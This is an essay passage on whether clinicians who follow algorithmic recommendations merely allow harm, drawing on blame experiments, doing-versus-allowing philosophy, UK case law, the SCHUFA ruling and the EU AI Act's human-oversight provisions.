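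Madanay and colleagues conclude that patients penalize radiologists who "undercall" an AI, meaning that they see less risk than it does, but not those who "overcall" it. The first conclusion is well supported, but the experiment lacks a comparison for the second, because no participant read about a radiologist who recommended immediate imaging without an AI. If people like prompt imaging and dislike overrides, the two reactions could cancel out and produce the same results. The chemotherapy experiments showed a similar cancellation between the effects of the standard dose and the AI's advice.

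Participants' general attitudes to medicine support this suspicion. Those who usually want as much treatment as possible agreed with the overcalling radiologist much more than people with moderate preferences did, while those who prefer to avoid treatment agreed less. The first group was about twice as large as the last, so the average hides a good deal of disapproval.

It is also unclear whether any of this applies to a blood thinner. Imaging carries little immediate danger, and a patient who has an unnecessary scan mostly loses time. A doctor who overrides advice to withhold a blood thinner is also providing more care, but the drug can cause a fatal bleed. Participants in the lung experiment never learned the outcome and didn't assign blame. An experiment on blame would need a patient harmed by the extra care.

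### When the recommended act is fatal

People might accept that a doctor who ordered a recommended scan merely went along with the recommendation. They seem less likely to say this of someone who fired a missile or turned off a ventilator on an algorithm's recommendation. Killing is so clearly an act, and so clearly needs a reason, that a recommendation should hardly change how people classify it.

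*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2019) provides a hard test in which a military pilot is about to launch a missile at terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing. Military and legal commanders have approved the strike, but it endangers a child. The pilot either launches the missile or cancels the strike. In other versions, an autonomous drone or an AI makes the decision instead.

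Participants judged the pilot more harshly for canceling than for launching. In the first study, 26% called canceling morally wrong, compared with 15% for launching. In a later study, participants assigned over 20 points more blame for canceling, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ordinary omission bias would produce the opposite pattern, because the pilot who cancels kills nobody directly.

The commanders' approval explains only part of the gap in blame. About 83% of participants thought the pilot *should* launch, so a pilot who canceled went against the participants' preference as well as the commanders'. To separate the two, the researchers wrote a version in which the commanders give the pilot full authority to decide. The gap shrank to 8.5 points. This suggests that more than half of the original gap came from departing from an approved plan, although the change narrowly missed statistical significance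 (p = 0.07).

The prediction about fatal acts therefore fails here in one respect, because following protected the pilot even when it meant killing. But this doesn't support reclassification. Malle and colleagues think participants saw the pilot as more justified in launching because the commanders had approved it, and on this justification explanation the pilot has certainly acted. The explanation also fits the difference between humans and machines. Participants thought both were equally obliged to launch, and *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021) summarizes this research as showing that people impose the same norms on both. Yet canceling did not add the same blame for a machine as for a human, perhaps because participants saw the machine as less bound by the chain of command.

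The approval in these stories came from human superiors, who have authority that an algorithm lacks. A medical experiment comes closer to algorithmic advice. In *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues (2025) asked 1,154 people about a man who has been in a coma for five years and will probably never wake up. Either a senior physician or an AI gives a recommendation, and either a junior physician or a robot then decides whether to turn off his life support.

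Participants approved less of turning off life support when an AI had made the recommendation or a robot had made the decision. Approval was 0.63 points lower on a seven-point scale when both the recommender and the decision-maker were machines than when both were human. Approval of keeping life support on did not depend on who was involved. An AI's advice thus seems to protect a doctor less from disapproval than a colleague's advice does when the decision ends a life.

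This study cannot show whether a recommendation protects a doctor from blame at all, because no doctor in it decided without one. Turning off a ventilator is a physical action, but many people regard it as letting the patient die, so the experiment is also not a clean test of whether following a recommendation to kill feels like acting.

The veterinary radiologists' results are weak evidence that advice has less influence when the stakes are grave. Among AI-flagged findings that needed immediate care, the radiologists reported 67% when they saw the flag first and 65% when they decided first. Among less serious flagged findings, they reported 76% and 65%. But Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing their results, and it concerns diagnoses, not deadly acts. None of these experiments varied whether the act could be undone. Researchers could do so by describing the same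 blood thinner with and without an effective antidote.

### Which conditions have evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest for prior decisions, visibly dangerous advice and overrides toward more care. In these cases, people mostly behaved or judged as expected if following had lost its advantage. The results on abstention and on advice to do nothing fit the predictions less well, and the drone-strike experiments partly contradict the prediction about fatal acts. In every condition, the claim about how following *feels* is still a prediction.

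| Condition | What researchers observed | What remains a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The person has already decided | Radiologists rarely changed an answer to match the AI's | Changing it feels like an action |
| The advice looks dangerous | Doctors would have stopped most unsafe doses | Those who let one through would feel they had acted |
| The advice is to do nothing | Support moved clinicians toward leaving patients on a drip | Holding back on advice feels like an action when people expect a rescue |
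| The system gives no answer | Clinicians missed more treatments than without AI | Treating feels as it did before there was an AI |
| Overriding means more care | Patients disagreed more with a radiologist who advised less testing than the AI, but not with one who advised more | People would be as lenient after the extra care had caused harm |
| The recommended act is fatal | People blamed a pilot more for canceling an approved strike, and approved less of ending life support when an AI advised it | A recommendation from an algorithm can't make a fatal act feel like an omission |

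## Whether the label lightens responsibility

Suppose researchers did find that doctors who follow an algorithm feel they have merely let something happen. A doctor whose patient bled might then offer this feeling as a defense:

1. Allowing harm is less serious than doing harm.
2. A professional who follows a recommendation only allows its result.
3. Therefore, following a recommendation carries less responsibility than overriding it.

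"Responsibility" here means how far the doctor really is at fault, which neither doctors' feelings nor jurors' verdicts can settle.

The argument has a gap even if both premises are true, because neither concerns overriding. A doctor who rejects advice to give a blood thinner lets the illness cause the clot, so this doctor, too, may only have allowed harm. The conclusion follows only if overriding does harm rather than allowing it.

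### Whether allowing harm is less serious than doing it

Suppose you are a mountain rescue worker driving two badly injured men to the hospital when you see a boulder rolling toward a third man, Charlie. If you stop to save Charlie, the other two will die. Most people think you may drive on. Now suppose the boulder is blocking the road instead, and you can get through in time only by pushing it down onto Charlie. The outcome is the same, but few people think you may push it.

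In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard (2024) uses these cases to introduce the principle that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it. Woollard thinks that if we gave up this principle, we would have to revise morality radically, either letting people kill to protect their own projects or requiring them to make constant sacrifices to save strangers.

The modern debate began with Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), which based the distinction on rights. People have a right not to be interfered with and a right to some help, and interfering usually takes more to justify than not helping. Quinn tried to explain why in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989), arguing that if others could injure you whenever they stood to gain more than you stood to lose, your body would in effect belong to the community.

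Critics replied that this shows only that *some* rights must take priority, not why these should. Woollard answers that something belongs to you only if you have two protections. Your laptop isn't really yours if anyone may use it without asking, or if you must use it to type up a stranger's work whenever that would help the stranger more than it would burden you. People therefore need both a rule against doing harm and some freedom to allow it.

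These reasons apply less well to doctors than to strangers. A patient who agreed to a blood thinner after hearing about the risk of bleeding has had a say over what happens to their body. A doctor who has taken on a patient also can't object, as a stranger could, to the demands that the patient's needs create. The distinction between actions and omissions may therefore matter less for doctors than for strangers.

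Opponents look for cases in which it seems not to matter at all. James Rachels imagined that Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, most people struggle to see a moral difference between them. (Frances Kamm does see one. If killing one of the men could somehow bring the boy back to life, Kamm thinks we would be permitted to kill Smith but not Jones.)

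Bennett thinks the distinction between actions and omissions depends on how many other movements would have led to the same harm, which he considers morally irrelevant. Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, argues that the distinction appeals to people because it is useful in a morality made of simple rules. Almost anyone can obey "do not kill" if the rule covers only actions. If it also covered omissions, people would break it by failing to give to famine relief. The distinction is therefore necessary for a morality of rules but not for one that judges conduct by its consequences.

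Quinn's reply to Rachels weakens the doctor's excuse the most, even though Quinn was defending the distinction between causing and allowing harm. For Quinn, the principle concerns how much justification harm needs, not how bad unjustified harm is. The police, for example, need less justification to enter your home than your neighbors do, but if the police break in for no good reason, that is at least as bad as a neighbor doing so. Similarly, allowing a bleed may need less justification than causing one, but a doctor who allows it without any good reason may be just as much at fault. The most defensible form of the premise that allowing harm is less serious therefore doesn't help a doctor who had no justification.

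### Whether following only allows the result

In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by a person's role in the sequence of events that leads to the harm. You do harm if you start the sequence or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. You allow harm if you fail to stop a sequence already under way, or if you remove an obstacle that was holding it back. Removing an obstacle is an action, but Foot still classes it as allowing harm.

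Woollard concludes that whether a sequence is "already under way" depends on whether it is suitably independent of the person's behavior, rather than on timing, and concedes that Foot never fully explained what this independence means. In an example of Quinn's, a man who usually refuels an elderly neighbor's furnace rushes off one day to save some friends, and the neighbor freezes to death. The man only allowed the death, even though the neighbor was in no danger before he left.

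When a recommendation needs a doctor's signature, the patient gets no drug until the doctor signs. The signature starts the sequence that ends in the bleed, so by Foot's test a doctor who follows the advice does harm. A doctor who overrides the advice merely fails to stop the illness, which is the only sequence already under way. The argument that following the advice merely lets a sequence continue therefore gets things backwards for this kind of software.

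The premise that following a recommendation only allows harm is more plausible when the system orders the drug unless someone objects. The order then goes through automatically, and a doctor who stays silent fails to stop it.

Quinn might still say that some silent doctors do harm. Woollard's *The New Trolley Problem* describes Quinn's case of a passenger on a train that is on its way to save five people. The passenger could stop the train before it hits someone on the track, but lets it run on because the five would die if it stopped. Quinn thinks the passenger does harm *through* the train, because the passenger controls it and wants it to continue. A doctor who reads a pending order, agrees with it and lets it run also has control and wants the order to continue. A doctor who never opens the message has no such intention and would only allow the bleed. If the label determined responsibility,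 the careless doctor would be less responsible for the bleed than the careful one.

Woollard doubts that control and intention determine whether someone does harm or only allows it. Someone who could block a rolling log with a stone, but lets it roll because they want it to hit an enemy, has both control and intention and still seems only to allow the injury. A driver who is too frightened to swerve when the car skids toward a pedestrian does not intend to hit anyone, but does harm, because we treat the car as an extension of the driver.

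We have no such settled understanding of driverless cars. Woollard suggests there may be no correct answer about who counts as doing what the car does until people agree on a convention. Hospital software that places orders by itself seems similar. If a hospital announced that every order issued in a doctor's name was that doctor's act, and everyone came to accept this, a doctor who said nothing could hardly claim to have merely let the order happen.

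### Who supplied the treatment

A doctor who cancels an order or stops a drug removes something that would have protected the patient from a clot. Foot seems to class all such removals as allowing harm, while Quinn seems to class them all as doing harm because each requires an action.

Jeff McMahan's *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993) rejects both views. In his example, someone jumps from a burning building toward a net that a firefighter has just put in place. If the jumper's enemy takes the net away, the enemy kills the jumper. If the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, the firefighter only lets the jumper die.

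According to McMahan, people who remove protection merely allow harm if they supplied it themselves and it either still needs something from them or has not yet begun to work. Otherwise they do harm. One person can also act for another, so a second firefighter could move a net that the first had set up and still merely allow harm.

Suppose a doctor's own team has been giving a patient a blood thinner and must supply every dose. A doctor who stops the drug only allows a clot to form. The same is true of a doctor who cancels an automatic order before the first dose, if the software placed the order on the team's behalf. A hacker who canceled the same order would do harm. The table applies Foot's and McMahan's tests to each case, assuming that the team supplies the drug.

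| Advice | How the system works | Doctor who follows | Doctor who overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the drug | Needs a signature | Does harm (bleed) | Allows harm (clot) |
| Start the drug | Proceeds unless canceled | Allows harm (bleed) | Allows harm (clot) |
| Stop the drug | Needs a signature | Allows harm (clot) | Does harm (bleed), by continuing the doses |
| Stop the drug | Proceeds unless canceled | Allows harm (clot) | Does harm (bleed), by continuing the doses |

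Following the advice counts as less serious than overriding it only when the advice is to stop the drug. But stopping the drug would also count as allowing the clot if no algorithm had recommended it. When the advice is to start the drug, following it is never less serious than overriding it, even if the system proceeds by itself.

Woollard's own view is more promising for the doctor. Suppose someone is jumping from a burning building, and a man takes away the net to save his wife from another fire. He merely allows the jumper to die if the net is his, but he does harm if it belongs to the jumper, though his motive is the same. Similarly, if the system's order gives a patient a claim to a drug, a doctor who cancels the order does harm, while one who stays silent only allows it, as the argument requires. But it is hard to see why a computer's order alone would give the patient that claim.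 The claim more likely depends on whether the drug is good treatment, which the doctor still has to judge.

Some philosophers think these classifications already contain a moral judgment. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) objects to McMahan's relying on whether the resources "properly belong" to the person who withdraws them, because removing the protection is the same act with the same effect whoever does it. On this criticism, McMahan calls some removals "letting die" because they are permissible, which is the mistake he warns others against. McMahan had admitted in 1993 that the intuitions behind the distinction may be less well grounded than one would wish.

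Experiments give some support to this suspicion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Fiery Cushman and colleagues in which people's moral views of an act influenced whether they called it doing or allowing. This is a serious problem for the doctor's excuse. If people call following a recommendation "just letting it happen" because they already find it forgivable, they can't then use that label as a reason to forgive it.

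### The Bland case

In *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had to classify a withdrawal of treatment. Tony Bland, a young Liverpool supporter, had been completely unaware of the world since the Hillsborough stadium disaster more than three years earlier. A feeding tube kept him alive, and the hospital asked whether his doctors could lawfully stop using it. The court ruled that they could.

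Lord Goff, one of the five judges, admitted that "omission" may seem an odd description when a doctor takes a positive step to end life support. He used it anyway, because he saw no relevant difference between stopping life support and never starting it. In both cases, the doctor lets the patient die of an existing condition.

Physical movement therefore doesn't determine whether the law treats conduct as an act or an omission. A doctor who clicks "stop" on an algorithm's advice might likewise commit only an omission. But the ruling doesn't help a doctor who signs an order for a blood thinner, because the drug causes the bleed, not the patient's existing condition.

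In *Re A (Conjoined Twins)* (2001), the Court of Appeal considered an operation to separate twins that would kill the weaker one. The judges classed the operation as a positive act of invasive surgery, not a withdrawal of treatment, but still held that it was lawful. Courts have thus permitted a life-ending omission in one case and a life-ending act in another.

The 2005 critique of McMahan disputes that removing the feeding tube in *Bland* was an omission. It argues that doctors let a patient die if they don't replace an empty bag of food, but cause the death if they remove the tube, because removal changes the patient's situation in a way that leads to death. The critique objects that by calling the removal an omission, the judges avoided having to explain how it differed from active euthanasia, which remained illegal. It doesn't conclude that removing the tube was wrong.

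### Why a duty of care defeats the excuse

Lord Goff ruled that an omission of this kind is generally lawful unless it breaches a duty to the patient. *Procedures on Withdrawal of Life Support Treatment*, a summary of the case, quotes similar reasoning from Lord Browne-Wilkinson, who held that if the doctors had no right to continue feeding Bland, they couldn't breach a duty by stopping. The omission was lawful because the doctors no longer had a duty to feed him. If they had stopped feeding a patient who was likely to recover, that would also have been an omission, but almost certainly an unlawful one.

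Even if following a recommendation only allows harm, and allowing harm is less serious than doing it, this may not excuse the doctor. Doctors traditionally have no legal duty to answer a call from a stranger, but once they accept a patient, the patient relies on them, and they can be liable for failing to treat. Similarly, a mother who doesn't feed her baby may, strictly speaking, let it die rather than kill it, but few people would think this excuses her. A doctor whose job is to check automatic orders, and who lets a dangerous one through, has failed to do what the patient relied on them to do.

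A duty of care doesn't make doctors at fault for every bad outcome. Suppose a doctor reads the patient's record, finds the advice to treat sensible and follows it, and the patient bleeds. The doctor may have done nothing wrong, but only because they took care and had good reason to treat, not because following the advice was an omission. A doctor who overrode the advice with as much care and as good a reason should be judged the same way, even though mock jurors usually blame overriding more.

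A duty can also become stronger after the doctor has followed the advice. Suppose a doctor signs an order at noon for a drug that a nurse will give at six. At three, a test shows that the patient is already bleeding. Doing nothing now would be an omission, but it would let the doctor's own earlier act do harm. In a similar example from philosophy, someone poisons a teapot in the morning and can still warn the person who will drink from it that afternoon. Jason Hanna argues that the poisoner must give the warning even if this means leaving five strangers to drown. Someone who had no part in any of these deaths would be right to save the five.

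Hanna doesn't conclude that a failure to warn is as serious as a new killing. Suppose the poisoner could deliver the warning only by driving over an innocent person lying unconscious in the road. Driving over that person seems wrong even if five people are about to drink the tea. Letting one's own earlier act do harm seems to fall somewhere between doing harm and merely allowing it. If so, a doctor who signed an order and later learned that it was dangerous has more reason to cancel it than a colleague who noticed the danger.

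### How European law treats acceptance

People who accept a score or recommendation could call their part a formality, while those who produced it could say they only gave advice. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered such an arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan, and banks use its scores when they decide whether to lend.

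EU data protection law restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly serious effect on them. SCHUFA produced its scores automatically but didn't grant or refuse loans. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, the difficult question was whether a score could count as a "decision".

In the SCHUFA case, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score could itself count as an automated decision if a bank or other third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter a contract. The court relied on the German judges' account of how banks behaved. According to the law firm TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

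The judges thus considered how much the score influenced the decision in practice, not just who formally made it. By that standard, the algorithm in the Nashville trial was far from making the decisions, since doctors declined about three quarters of its advice. An algorithm whose advice doctors nearly always accepted would come closer to doing so, although the ruling concerned contracts, not medical treatment.

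The court treated the score as the decision when it considered whether data protection rules applied to the credit agency. It didn't release the bank from its own duties or rule on how to divide the blame for a wrongly refused loan. The judgment therefore doesn't show that a bank employee who accepts the score has decided nothing. Both the agency that produces the score and the bank that acts on it can be responsible for the refusal.

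The EU's AI Act goes further in protecting a person's ability to reject a recommendation. Article 14 requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt the system.

Article 14 makes it harder for a doctor to claim that following a recommendation left nothing to decide, though it doesn't specify when to override a system or who must compensate a patient who bleeds. Its effect on the doctor's claim depends on whether the doctor can override the system in practice. If a hospital gives doctors ten seconds to review each order, much of the fault for missed errors lies with the hospital. The experiment on manual control, in which observers blamed people who had no time to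 intervene, suggests that doctors might get the blame anyway.

The article doesn't yet apply to most of the systems it covers. The rules for many high-risk systems were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that entered into force on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Under the new dates in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, systems for uses that the Act lists separately must comply from December 2, 2027, and AI in products that already fall under EU safety law from August 2, 2028.

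The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses with the 2027 date and medical devices among the products with the 2028 date. Software that recommends blood thinners for individual patients would probably count as a medical device, so Article 14 is unlikely to apply to it before August 2028. Doctors who use such software already owe their patients a duty of care.
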